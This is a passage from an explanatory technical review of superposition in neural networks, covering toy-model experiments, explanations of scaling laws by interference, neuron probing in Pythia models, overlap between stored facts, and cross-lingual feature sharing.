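The first test used 12 features whose correlations formed a ring, with each feature correlated most strongly with its neighbours. With fewer than six dimensions, a ReLU network arranged the feature directions in a circle that matched the ring. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged them in antipodal pairs, in which two features point in opposite directions. With 12 dimensions, each feature had its own dimension and the overlap disappeared.

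They then studied the networks that compress word lists, using 10,000 common words from Wikipedia. With 200 dimensions, the word directions formed distinct clusters, such as verbs, names and sports. With 800, the clusters were weaker, but they returned when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

For rarer words, the narrow networks partly stored the words' usual context. "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members are too rare to get nearly independent dimensions. Given one of these words alone, the network recovered almost nothing of it. In real passages, it explained more than half of each word's variance, because the other words in the passage were associated with the band. For 81% of the passages containing "Beatles", the network recovered the word more accurately in context than alone. If small language models do something similar, a probe could succeed on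 a concept that the model has stored only as part of a topic, then fail when the concept appears in an unusual context.

Different concepts also separate at different widths. As Prieto and colleagues widened the layer, the months of the year became nearly perpendicular while the first ten Roman numerals still overlapped in numerical order. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could read the 522 most frequent words, and another 4,073 needed a nonlinear decoder. The common words were thus free of harmful interference first, much as the important features were in the capacity example.

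A ring of directions can also form without correlations in the inputs. Prieto and colleagues trained two networks on inputs that had no correlations to copy. One learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, and produced circles. The other learned the relative positions of US cities and produced a map. Both tasks required the underlying quantities, such as a city's coordinates. The circle of weekdays in GPT-2 small could come from correlations or from a similar need for the underlying quantity.

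### Sharing a neuron when there is room for everyone

The hidden layer in the original experiment has no activation function, so its individual dimensions have no special meaning. Elhage and colleagues turned these dimensions into neurons by adding a ReLU. In networks with ten features and five neurons, many neurons became dedicated to a single feature. As the features became sparser, more neurons became polysemantic, and some networks contained both kinds. The polysemantic neurons arose because the networks had too few neurons to give each feature its own.

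In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) found that a neuron can represent several features even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. They call this incidental polysemanticity. They trained a similar network with at least as many neurons as features, and penalized the total size of the hidden activations.

At the start of training, each feature has small random weights to every neuron. The benefit of representing the feature increases each weight in proportion to its size, while the penalty shrinks all of them by the same fixed amount. Large weights therefore grow and small ones vanish, until one neuron represents the whole feature. This is usually the neuron that had the largest weight at the start, and it can be the same neuron for two features. If their weights to it have the same sign, the features interfere and only one remains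 on that neuron. If the signs are opposite, the output ReLU sets the interference to zero and both features remain.

Two features start with the same strongest neuron with probability 1/m, and half of those pairs have opposite signs. Since d features form about d²/2 pairs, the expected number of shared neurons is about

$$\frac{d^2}{4m}$$

For 256 features, the formula predicts about 64 shared neurons in a layer of 256 and about four in a layer of 4,096. Experiments across that range of widths fitted the formula well. The expected number would fall to one in a layer of about 16,000. Wider layers have fewer accidentally shared neurons if the number of features stays fixed, but if it grows in proportion to the width, the fraction of neurons that are shared stays the same.

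The effect may be weaker in practice. Each training input had only one active feature, so sharing a neuron never caused an error. If features sometimes occurred together, training would favor separating them. However, Lecomte and colleagues also produced the effect with random noise in the neurons instead of the penalty, so it doesn't depend on one particular training setup. A neuron can become polysemantic by chance because of its starting weights, and stay that way if nothing in training favors separating its features.

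### Can 50 neurons compute 100 functions?

Storing features is easier than computing with them, and the theory leaves open whether training finds shared circuits for computation. In an early positive case, Elhage and colleagues trained a network that learned to output the absolute values of more sparse features than it had neurons. Researchers have since disputed a larger example.

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network with only 50 neurons to output x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 sparse inputs between −1 and 1. They wanted a test case for a method that splits a network's weights into separate mechanisms. The obvious strategy is to use one neuron for each of 50 inputs and ignore the other 50 ReLUs. The trained network achieved a lower loss than this strategy would, and appeared to spread all 100 functions over its neurons. They called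 this "compressed computation" and avoided claiming that it was computation in superposition, because they suspected that it depended too little on sparsity.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the design. The network carried its inputs along 100 fixed random directions in a 1,000-dimensional vector, and added the neurons' output to a copy of that vector. Random directions overlap slightly, so the copy of each input contained small amounts of the other 99. To produce the right answer, the neurons had to correct for this as well as compute the ReLUs. Their actual target was

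$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx$$

where the matrix M describes the mixing between inputs.

When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, removing the mixing, the network did no better on sparse inputs than the obvious strategy. Its advantage grew with the strength of the mixing up to about 0.03, which is also the typical overlap between random directions in 1,000 dimensions. They also tested whether mixing merely helps training find a solution that works on the clean task. When they continued training a mixed network without the mixing, its loss immediately returned to that of the obvious strategy. The explanation is incomplete, since a solution they built by hand from M alone beat the obvious strategy but didn't match the trained network. Shi and colleagues note that the curves come from single training runs. Still, the result with M set to zero is strong evidence that the lower loss didn't come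 from computing 100 ReLUs.

Changing the loss did produce a shared solution. *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) removed the mixing and trained 50 neurons to compute ReLU(x) for 100 inputs, about two of which were active at a time. With the usual squared error, the network computed only half of the functions. With the fourth power of the error, it computed all 100 about equally well. Every exponent tested from 2.5 to 8 had the same effect.

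This may be because interference consists of many small errors, and a higher exponent gives them less weight relative to one large error. Suppose one input is active at strength 1, and a shared code leaks 0.1 into each of the 99 other outputs. The leaks add 0.99 to the squared error, about as much as missing the active input altogether. They add only 0.0099 to the fourth-power error, while missing the input still adds 1.

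In the resulting code, each input activates five to seven neurons, and each neuron is active for 10 to 12 inputs. To check that the set of active neurons identifies the input, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the activation values that one input produced and placed them on another input's neurons. The network's strongest output then matched the second input in every pair they tested. They also rebuilt the network from a list of which neurons belong to which input and three numbers: a weight for neurons in the code, a weight for all others, and a scale for the output. The rebuilt network's loss was 1.13 times that of the trained network, compared with about 28 times for the obvious strategy. A code designed by hand, with five neurons per input, did about as well.

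This is good evidence that training can find computation in superposition, and the code resembles the random sparse one that Hänni and colleagues proposed in theory. But the network's outputs are systematically too small, which keeps the leaks down, and it has only one layer, so errors can't build up. The result also depends on the loss. Language models are trained on a different loss, based on the probability they give to the next token, so the outcomes for squared and fourth-power error on a list of features don't carry over to them directly.

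### From toy networks to language models

Bhagat and colleagues knew exactly what the network had to compute, so they could settle their question by deleting one term. When the features are known, an experimenter can change a single property, such as sparsity, and attribute the result to it. Experiments on toy networks can therefore show that a cause is sufficient. For example, a narrow layer and sparse features are enough to produce superposition, even when nothing else in the training encourages it.

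A cause that is sufficient in a toy network may not be the one at work in a language model, where several causes can operate at once. The experimenter also chooses the number of features, their sparsity and their importance. These choices largely determine the result, and nobody knows the corresponding values for a language model. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

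For their pictures of individual neurons, Elhage and colleagues trained 1,000 networks per setting and showed the one with the lowest loss, although they say typical solutions were often similar. Developers of a large language model can't choose among 1,000 finished runs, so its final arrangement of concepts may be further from the optimum. Researchers therefore have to measure language models directly to find out how common superposition is in them and whether it declines with size.

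## Interference as an explanation of why wider models have lower loss

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token, and it falls smoothly as models grow. This fall is usually described by a power law, in which one part of the loss stays fixed and the rest shrinks in proportion to 1/size^β. Most explanations of the exponent β start from the data and attribute the lower loss of larger models to their learning rarer features. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) proposed in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that language models already represent nearly all their features, and that extra width lowers the loss by reducing interference. If they are right, loss curves are indirect evidence that superposition does less harm in wider models, even if it is just as common.

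### Turning superposition up and down

Liu, Liu and Gore trained versions of the toy network of Elhage and colleagues with 1,000 features and widths from 10 to 100. All features were equally important, but the probability that the i-th most common feature was active was proportional to 1/i^α, so a higher α means a steeper drop in frequency from common features to rare ones.

Elhage and colleagues controlled superposition by changing how sparse the features were. That also changes the data, so Liu, Liu and Gore used weight decay instead. A strong penalty on large weights shrinks the directions of rare features to almost nothing, and the network keeps roughly as many features as it has dimensions. Liu, Liu and Gore call this weak superposition. With a negative penalty, which they call strong superposition, training pushes every direction towards length 1, and the network keeps all 1,000 features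 with overlapping directions.

In the weak regime, the loss comes from the dropped features. Each one costs about its frequency times its average squared strength when active. If a network of width m keeps the m most common features, the loss is proportional to the summed frequency of the rest:

$$L \propto \sum_{i>m} i^{-\alpha} \approx \int_m^\infty i^{-\alpha}\,di = \frac{m^{-(\alpha-1)}}{\alpha-1}$$

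The loss therefore falls with width as a power law with exponent α − 1, provided α is above 1 and there are many features. If the feature frequencies don't follow a power law, the loss doesn't either.

In the strong regime the model drops no features, and the loss comes from interference. The squared error is proportional to the squared overlap between feature directions. When the directions are spread evenly, the squared overlap averages about 1/m, which is close to the Welch bound. The bias and ReLU remove some of the error, but the rest still falls as 1/m, so the exponent is about 1 for a wide range of α.

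This stops being true when feature frequencies fall off very steeply, because the network then gives common features more room than rare ones. A rough argument gives the new exponent. At most m(m + 1)/2 directions, or about m²/2, can all overlap equally at the Welch bound. If the network arranges that many common features well, and the rarer ones account for most of the loss, the sum above starts at m²/2 instead of m, and the loss is proportional to m^(−2(α−1)).

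| Steepness of frequencies, α | Exponent if rare features are dropped | Exponent if all features are kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.2 | about 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | about 1 |
| 2 | 1 | approaches 2 |

An exponent near 1 can thus come from interference, or from the network dropping features when α is near 2. Distinguishing the two requires knowing α or checking directly whether the network drops features.

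### Would ordinary training keep every feature?

Negative weight decay pushes the network to keep every feature, so the experiment doesn't show that a network would do this without that pressure. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained networks of different widths without forcing them to keep every feature. The networks had 10,000 equally common features, about 50 of them active at a time. Narrow networks kept more features than they had dimensions but dropped the rest, even though all the features were equally useful. The share of features kept rose with width and reached 100% at a critical width. Below this width the loss fell slowly as width increased, and above it the loss fell approximately as 1/m.

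Dropping a feature costs a fixed amount of error, while keeping it costs interference that shrinks as the layer widens. With d features and k active at a time on average, the two balance at a width of order

$$m^* \sim k \log\frac{d}{k}$$

The same expression gives the width required for sparse optimization. For 50 active features out of 10,000, it is about 265, ignoring a constant of order 1. Guo and colleagues also found that the critical width rises when some features are rarer than others, because the rarest are the last to get a direction.

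Nobody knows k or d for a language model, and the critical width depends heavily on them. With 20 active features out of 50,000, the critical width would be about 160, and even the smallest Pythia model would be much wider than that. With 200 active features out of 12 million, it would be about 2,200, and the Pythia models up to 1.4 billion parameters would be too narrow to represent every feature. In that case, widening a model could add features until it reached the critical width and reduce interference after that.

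### The test on language models

Language models don't minimise squared error. Their loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the token that actually came next. The output layer has one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and a token's score is the dot product of its vector with the model's final activation vector. Suppose the scores would be exactly right except for small interference errors η. To leading order, the loss rises by

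$$\Delta L \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(\eta)$$

where the variance is taken over tokens, weighted by their correct probabilities. The first-order terms cancel, so the extra loss again depends on squared overlap. If the overall scale of the scores doesn't change with width, it should fall as 1/m.

Liu, Liu and Gore checked this on four families of open models, GPT-2, OPT, Pythia and Qwen, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and its output vector as the feature's direction. The models represented essentially the whole vocabulary, and the average squared overlap between the vectors was close to 1/m, where m is the model's width. They fitted a power law in width to the models' losses and found an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04.

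Word frequencies in ordinary text are roughly proportional to 1/rank, so α is about 1. At that α, the exponent would be close to zero if wider models improved only by adding tokens that narrower ones had dropped, whereas interference predicts an exponent of 1. The fitted exponent is far from zero and close to 1, although it is about two standard errors below 1.

### Objections

The frequency argument works only if tokens are the right features. In their conference slides, Liu, Liu and Gore call treating tokens as features a "naive mapping". A language model has to give every token a probability, so training pushes the model to keep a vector for each one. No similar requirement forces it to keep a direction for an abstract feature such as "this text is sarcastic". If the frequencies of abstract features had an α of 1.9, a model that dropped the rare ones would also have an exponent of 0.9.

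The overlaps are also weaker evidence than they look, because random vectors have an average squared overlap of 1/m too. An untrained output layer would therefore give the same result. The measurement does rule out a model that gives each token its own dimension, but tens of thousands of tokens already made that impossible with a few thousand dimensions. Shi and colleagues object that the geometry of the output layer can't identify the mechanism behind the loss. Most of a model's features are in its inner layers, where Liu, Liu and Gore didn't measure overlap.

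A more serious problem is that depth usually grows along with width. If depth grows in proportion to the width m, the number of parameters is proportional to m³, so any process that makes loss inversely proportional to the cube root of the parameter count will also make it proportional to 1/m. Researchers usually find a relationship close to this cube root. Even at a fixed depth, doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of parameters, so the larger model can also compute more.

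Liu, Liu and Gore later tried to separate the effects, together with Sara Kangaslahti. Their paper, *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti et al., 2026), fitted separate terms for width, depth and data to about 200 reconstructed results from Chinchilla, a set of models that DeepMind trained to study scaling. The width exponent was 0.98 ± 0.08. This answers part of the objection, because the width term remains when depth has its own term. But the fit assumes that the effects of width and depth add up, and it doesn't address the number of parameters.

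Other model families provide weaker evidence. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, fitted a 1/m term to Pythia after excluding the two smallest models, which left six models for estimating three coefficients. They concede that the Pythia evidence on width and depth is less conclusive than their evidence on training time. In a third family, Farseer, width is exactly proportional to depth, so no fit can separate their effects.

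The cleanest available design holds the parameter count fixed and varies how the parameters are divided between depth and width. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, trained small language models in 152 shapes, at twelve sizes from 0.3 to 50 million parameters. The best depth grew as the parameter count to the power 0.46. If the loss contained one term proportional to 1/width and another proportional to 1/depth, the best depth should instead grow as the cube root of the parameter count. For this kind of formula to give 0.46, the exponent for width would have to be about 1.7 times the exponent for depth.

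This is some evidence against the simple formula, but not strong evidence against interference at larger scales. The models were tiny, and the larger ones saw more data. They also read text as bytes, with a vocabulary of 256, so a model wider than 256 wouldn't need any overlap between its output vectors. Sun and colleagues found that, among models with at least 10 million parameters, shapes with lower loss had outputs that reacted less strongly to changes in the input. But their measure combines the strength of these reactions with how much they overlap, so it doesn't isolate interference either.

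Finally, a matching exponent can't identify a cause when several causes predict it. Redundancy is the most awkward alternative because it is the opposite use of extra width. If a wider network stores more copies of a feature, as in the image classifiers of Doimo and colleagues, averaging out their independent noise also reduces the squared error as 1/m. The same loss curve could therefore mean that wider models have less overlap between features or more copies of them.

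### Training speed

Interference may also affect how quickly a network learns. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a "student" network learns to copy a fixed "teacher" that multiplies each of 1,024 features by its own constant. The i-th feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^a and a constant of 1/i^b. One kind of student has a dimension for every feature, while the other passes the features through a narrower layer along fixed random directions.

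Without the bottleneck, the student learns each feature at a speed proportional to the feature's frequency. By time t it has learned about the first t^(1/a) features, and nearly all of the remaining loss comes from those after them. Summing their contributions gives

$$L(t) \propto t^{-(a+2b-1)/a}$$

Without the bottleneck, the exponent for a = 1.1 and b = 0 is only 0.09, so doubling the training time reduces the loss by about 6%. With the bottleneck, Chen and colleagues found an exponent of about 1 in the middle of training for all the values of a and b they tried, so doubling the time halved the part of the loss that was still falling. They attribute this to mixing, where each dimension carries both common and rare features, so the student learns all of them in parallel instead of learning the rare ones later. Learned directions gave nearly the same exponents as random ones.

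The narrow student's advantage is temporary, because interference eventually stops its loss from falling. Across widths from 32 to 512, the final loss fell as a power of width, with an exponent of 1.30 ± 0.01. Chen and colleagues regard this as consistent with Liu, Liu and Gore, but the exponent is clearly above 1. Part of the difference may come from the widest students, which had half as many dimensions as features. For d features in m dimensions, the least possible average squared overlap is (d − m)/(m(d − 1)), which falls faster than 1/m at those widths. Its average exponent over the whole range is about 1.24.

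It's doubtful that the speed result carries over to language models. The student without a bottleneck also had no bias or ReLU, so superposition wasn't the only difference between the two students. Chen and colleagues say the exponent of 1 appears only with the bias and ReLU, and they can't yet explain why it is 1. In language models, the part of the loss that depends on training time falls much more slowly, with an exponent of about 1/3. Liu and Gore attribute this to the function that turns scores into probabilities, not to superposition.

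### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Changing the frequencies of features would show whether wider models have lower loss because they have less interference or because they drop fewer features. An experimenter could train language models of several widths on artificial text in which α is 1.2, then repeat this with α at 1.5. The width exponent should rise from about 0.2 to 0.5 if the narrower models drop rare features, but stay near 1 if interference dominates. The experimenter should keep depth fixed, and could use fewer ordinary neurons in each layer as the token vectors get longer, so that the parameter count barely changes.

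The explanations also differ in which features should improve. If a wider model has lower loss because it represents more features, the improvement should be concentrated on rare features that a probe can't find in the narrower model. If the cause is reduced interference, the wider model should improve on features that the narrower model does represent, mainly on inputs where other features with overlapping directions are active. If the extra neurons are redundant, removing random neurons from the wide model until it is as narrow as the small one should raise the loss by little more than the reduced averaging accounts for, and the remaining neurons should include recognisable copies.

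One could test the output layer's role by narrowing only the last step. For example, a model of width 4,096 could be trained from the start to compress its final activation vector to 1,024 dimensions before scoring the tokens, with almost everything else unchanged. If overlap between output vectors causes the width-dependent part of the loss, that part should become about four times as large. If it hardly changes, the cause must lie in the inner layers, and investigating it there requires comparing the features themselves across models of different sizes.

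## The same features compared in small and large language models

To see how a larger model handles a concept differently, researchers have to find it in models of several sizes. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) did this for more than 100 features in seven Pythia models ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

### Counting the neurons a concept needs

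Gurnee and colleagues studied features from ten groups, including the language of a text, the programming language of a file, parts of speech, compound words, and facts about people such as their occupation. They labelled examples of each feature and trained sparse probes to detect it from a single layer's neurons. Each probe could use up to 256 neurons at first. They then lowered the limit in steps, each time keeping the neurons with the largest weights and retraining the probe on those, until one neuron was left.

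They scored the probes on new examples with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the probe's detections that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases that it finds):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If the score hardly falls between 256 neurons and one, a single neuron carries most of the information, whereas a steep fall means the information is spread over several. Each model's reported score is that of its best layer, which slightly favours the larger models because 32 layers offer more chances of a good match than six.

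### Three neurons for "social security"

A language model reads "social security" as two tokens, although the phrase means something different from its parts. Gurnee and colleagues probed for 21 such compounds, comparing each with word pairs that contained only one of its two words. They found many individual neurons whose activations distinguished the compound from those pairs almost perfectly.

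On a wider range of text, the same neurons also fired for many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". In a search through 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on German words beginning with "Schönhe", so looking only at the strongest examples would be very misleading about what the neuron does.

Polysemantic neurons alone are weak evidence of superposition, but Gurnee and colleagues also showed how several of them can together identify one phrase. Three neurons in the same layer respond to "social security", and each also responds to many other things. These other things mostly differ between neurons, so the sum of the three activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens the researchers observed. If each neuron also fired on 1% of other phrases,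 independently of the other two, all three would fire together on only one other phrase in a million.

This resembles the shared codes that some toy networks learned. Phrases suit such a code because only one two-token phrase can end at any given token, so other phrases never interfere with it at that position. The demonstration shows that the sum identifies the phrase, but not that later layers use the sum.

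Gurnee and colleagues also looked for evidence in the weights. In theory, a neuron that contributes to many such codes should have large input weights and a large negative bias, which keeps it inactive when only part of a phrase is present. They found this combination mainly in the early layers, and suggest that the first quarter of a model's neuron layers use far more superposition than the rest.

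### Removing one French neuron

Some neurons in the middle layers seem to respond to a single broad property of the text. One neuron in the 1.0-billion-parameter model fires on the word "return" only if the surrounding program is written in Go, a programming language. Others respond to French. It's very hard to prove that such a neuron is monosemantic, because it might also respond to something too rare to show up in a sample. One French neuron also fires on French names in English text, which may or may not count as the same feature.

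Gurnee and colleagues then set one French neuron to zero and measured the loss. In the 70-million-parameter model, the loss on French text rose by 8% on average, while the loss on other languages barely changed. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, removing one neuron raised the loss on French text by 0.2%. The effect was 40 times smaller in a model with about 43 times as many neurons (524,000 versus 12,000), though two models aren't enough to establish a rule.

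The small model clearly depends more on this one neuron. The large model might have other neurons that carry the same signal, which would be redundancy. It might instead split its representation of French among neurons for French verbs, French names and so on, or its other components might compensate when the neuron is removed. It could also rely less on any general signal for French because it recognizes individual French words better. Removing a single neuron can't show which of these explanations is right.

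The probes don't settle the question either, because a probe built to use as few neurons as possible can leave out a neuron that duplicates one it already includes. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their method can therefore miss redundant neurons, and that finding them all would require removing neurons from the data and probing again.

### Three patterns as models grow

On average, larger models needed fewer neurons for a feature. The average hides considerable variation, which Gurnee and colleagues sort into three patterns:

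| Change in larger models | Where it appeared | Neurons a probe needs |
|---|---|---|
| The feature gets a neuron of its own | Programming languages, facts about people | Fewer |
| Little changes | Parts of speech, compound words | About the same |
| The feature splits into finer ones | Some simple properties of the text | More |

Text in capital letters illustrates how a feature can split across neurons in a larger model. A small model might have one neuron for all such text, while a larger one might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and people shouting on the internet. A probe for "capital letters" would then need several neurons in the larger model, even though that model represents such text in more detail.

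They explain the other two patterns by proposing that models learn features in order of how much each reduces the loss. Parts of speech are useful in almost every sentence, so even the smallest model has learned them, but a person's occupation matters much less often. This fits the capacity budget in the toy networks, where a wider layer first gave separate dimensions to features that had shared one. The average change with model size therefore also depends on which features a researcher tests. It would have been larger if more of them had been facts about people, and almost zero if all of them had been parts of speech.

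### Superposition or a combination of finer features?

Suppose a probe for "this person is an athlete" does badly with one neuron and well with five. The five neurons might be polysemantic and identify athletes only in combination, as in the "social security" example. Or each neuron might respond to athletes in one sport. In that case, "athlete" would be the union of five finer features, and the result would not be evidence of superposition.

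Checking which neurons fire together often shows whether each neuron covers one sport or several neurons encode each sport jointly. A given athlete should activate only one of these neurons in the first case and several in the second.

Comparing probes on one neuron with probes on several can't distinguish superposition from a concept that is an intersection of others. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of "living female soccer player", which a model could represent with one neuron for living people, one for women and one for soccer. A probe on any one of these neurons would do poorly and a probe on all three would do well, as with superposition. The remaining clue is what else each neuron responds to. A neuron for women should fire on other women, while the "social security" neurons fire on phrases with no apparent connection. But judging whether phrases are connected is partly subjective,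 and the labels given to neurons can be misleading. The neurons that seemed to represent types of athlete turned out to respond to anything about their sport, except for the hockey neuron, which apparently responded to Canada.

A neuron can also score well because the negative examples are easy to rule out. One neuron detected research paper titles with an F1 score above 0.95 on the probing data. In ordinary text, however, less than half of its activations were on paper titles, and the rest were on section headings. The randomly chosen negative examples included too few headings to lower the score.

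The number of neurons a probe needs to detect a concept is therefore a poor measure of superposition when comparing models of different sizes. If the probe needs more neurons in the larger model, that model may have split the concept. If it needs more in the smaller model, that model may be storing the concept in superposition, or it may not represent the concept at all, in which case the probe combines related features instead.

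### Overlap between stored facts

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) took a different approach in *Knowledge in Superposition*, measuring how much pairs of stored items overlap. They were investigating why language models deteriorate after dozens or hundreds of edits to individual facts.

The editing methods they studied treat part of each layer as a lookup table. When a model reads the name of a subject, such as a person or a product, the layer's neurons produce an activation vector k, which acts as the key. The layer's output weights turn this key into information about the subject. If an edit changes the output for subject i by some amount, the output for subject j changes by that amount times

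$$p(k_i, k_j) = \frac{k_i^\top C^{-1} k_j}{k_i^\top C^{-1} k_i}$$

Here C describes how strongly the activations vary in each direction over a large sample of text. Multiplying by the inverse of C puts all directions on an equal scale, which is called whitening. The edit doesn't change the second subject when p is 0, but gives it a tenth of the change when p is 0.1. Such errors add up over many edits.

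Hu and colleagues calculated p for every pair among 128 subjects in 11 models. They found nonzero overlaps in every layer of every model, with most values close to zero and a few large ones. They summarised the values by their kurtosis, which is high when there is a sharp peak at zero and a few extreme values. They take higher kurtosis to mean less superposition. Kurtosis tended to rise with model size within the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 families, but the two Llama 2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, had lower kurtosis than much smaller models from the other two families. Hu and colleagues attribute this to differences in architecture.

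Kurtosis is an awkward choice here because it describes the shape of a distribution, not its scale. Shrinking every overlap tenfold would leave it unchanged. It can also differ between models with the same average squared overlap. Suppose every pair in one model overlaps by either +0.1 or −0.1, while in another 99% of pairs don't overlap and the rest overlap by +1 or −1. The average squared overlap is 0.01 in both, but the kurtosis is 1 in the first model and 100 in the second. Rising kurtosis could therefore mean that the same total interference is concentrated in fewer pairs. Hu and colleagues have better evidence for the first layer of the GPT-2 models and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, where the overlaps themselves cluster more tightly around zero as model size increases.

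Some large overlaps persisted at every size. In the first layer, "Vladimir Mayakovsky" and "Vladimir Bukovsky" overlapped by more than 0.95 in all four models, and by 1.00 in GPT-J. "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" also reached 1.00 in GPT-J. Hu and colleagues suggest that the facts are closely related, but overlap in the first layer may reflect spelling more than knowledge. Editing methods usually take the key from the last token of a name. Both surnames end in "ovsky" and both product names end in "1", and the neurons in GPT-J's first layer receive only the current token, without context. If the last tokens match, the keys must be identical.

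Hu and colleagues also find higher kurtosis in early layers and conclude that superposition increases later in the model, whereas Gurnee and colleagues place most of it in the first quarter. But the two groups measured different things, and an early layer could pack thousands of phrases into shared neurons while keeping the keys of 128 particular names well apart. The results also depend on the choice of coordinates. The keys in two Llama 3 models were close to perpendicular after whitening but showed no such tendency before it.

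A layer with thousands of neurons could easily hold 128 keys that are all perpendicular to one another. The experiment measures overlap among a small sample of what the layer stores, and doesn't measure the total number of features. It supports the view that larger models in a family store facts with less overlap, but can't show whether they have less superposition in total.

### Separating context, and the effect of width

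For *Information Structure in Mappings*, Conklin (2025) ran 256,000 Wikipedia sentences through Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. He grouped the activation vectors by the current token, the latest two tokens, or the latest three, and measured how little the groups overlapped. This measure of separation did not require choosing particular facts or neurons. To compare models of different widths, he cut every vector into pieces of 32 dimensions and averaged the results over the pieces. A vector of width 128 gave four pieces, and one of width 5,120 gave 160.

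Pairs and triples of tokens were easier to separate in the larger models, and information about them took up a larger share of the activation space, while information about single tokens took up less. Larger models thus seem to use more of it for context.

The Pythia models differ in both depth and width, so Conklin repeated the analysis on versions of BERT, an older type of language model, that varied only one at a time. Widening a 12-layer model from 128 to 768 dimensions made pairs and triples significantly easier to separate. Increasing the number of layers from 2 to 12 at a fixed width had no clear effect. This is the only comparison in this section that isolates width from depth, and it supports the theoretical expectation that extra dimensions reduce overlap. But the widest of these models is only as wide as GPT-2 small, so the result may not extend to the much wider models in use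 today.

Gurnee and colleagues, by contrast, found little change with model size for compound words, which are also combinations of tokens. The two results are compatible because the methods differed. Gurnee and colleagues tested 21 compounds and used only the best layer, so a small model could score well with a single good layer. Conklin averaged over all layers and every combination in the text, most of which are rarer or less useful than "social security".

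### An intermediate concept in Gemma 2

To answer a question, a model may need concepts that appear in neither the question nor the answer. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) examines such concepts with puzzles like "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa," where the right continuation is "Ottawa". The prompt never mentions countries, but the natural way to solve the puzzle is to identify Oshawa's country, Canada, and then name its capital.

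The researchers tested whether Google's Gemma 2 model with 27 billion parameters works this way by copying activations from one prompt to another. For example, one prompt asks for the capital of the country where a city is located, and another asks for the telephone code of the country where a Swiss university is located. If some attention heads represent the country separately from the question, copying their output from the second prompt into the first should make the model favour "Bern", which is the answer to neither prompt.

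Two attention heads in one layer were enough to produce this effect. Copying their outputs put the predicted capital among the model's top ten answers at least 73% of the time and in first place more than 40% of the time. Before the change, it typically ranked in the hundreds or thousands. The heads also produced similar outputs for prompts that involved the same country, whatever the question.

Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters had a similar small set of heads, so it doesn't lack the mechanism altogether, but the heads' influence was much weaker and noisier, and the model solved far fewer of the puzzles. It's less clear whether a more crowded representation causes this weakness. When the prompt contained only two examples, the heads in the 27-billion-parameter model also had little influence, even though their outputs already differed noticeably between countries. A model can evidently represent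 a concept without making much use of it, which may explain some of the small model's weakness. Matching the two models on accuracy, for instance by using easier puzzles for the smaller one, would make the comparison more informative.

### Sharing concepts between languages

A model that reads several languages could represent the concept "small" once for all of them, or separately for each. Separate representations would be redundant because they store the same meaning several times. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller commercial models at the time, shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model did.

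The research article on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability site, describes the test. The researchers took paragraphs on many topics, had Claude translate them into French and Chinese, and recorded which estimated features were active anywhere in each version. For each layer and each pair of languages, they divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in at least one. If two versions each activate 1,000 features and have 500 in common, the score is 500/1,500, or one third. Some features are active in almost any text, so the researchers compared the scores with those of unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

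Features near the input and output were mostly specific to one language, while those in the middle were more often shared across languages. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features than the smaller model, especially between languages with different alphabets, such as English and Chinese. Further experiments indicated that Haiku uses these shared features. When the researchers replaced features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model gave synonyms in French and Chinese too, although the researchers had to set the new features to six times their normal strength.

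Here the larger model duplicates meaning less, even though it has more room to do so, which complicates the simple picture of small models as compact and large ones as redundant. One possible reason is that a shared concept learned in English also works in Chinese, so the model doesn't have to learn it twice. However, the smaller model may also understand Chinese less well, and so share few features because it lacks the concepts in Chinese rather than because it stores them separately. The score also depends on how finely the researchers' method divides the activations into features, a problem that affects all comparisons based on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and related tools.

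### Why SAE results are hard to compare

The features an SAE finds depend partly on how many units the researcher gives it and roughly how many are active at once. This complicates comparisons between small and large models, even though SAEs seem well suited to them because they don't need a list of concepts in advance.

*Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) explains this with coloured shapes. A small SAE might learn five features: circle, square, red, blue and green. Describing any one shape then takes two active units, one for its form and one for its colour. A larger SAE can have a unit for each of the six combinations, such as "red circle", and describe every shape with a single unit. Training rewards an SAE for using few active units, so it favours units for combinations when there is room for them. In the same underlying model, the smaller SAE therefore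 finds general features and the larger one finds specific ones. In practice, one well-known SAE had 4,096 units, and a follow-up project used up to 34 million.

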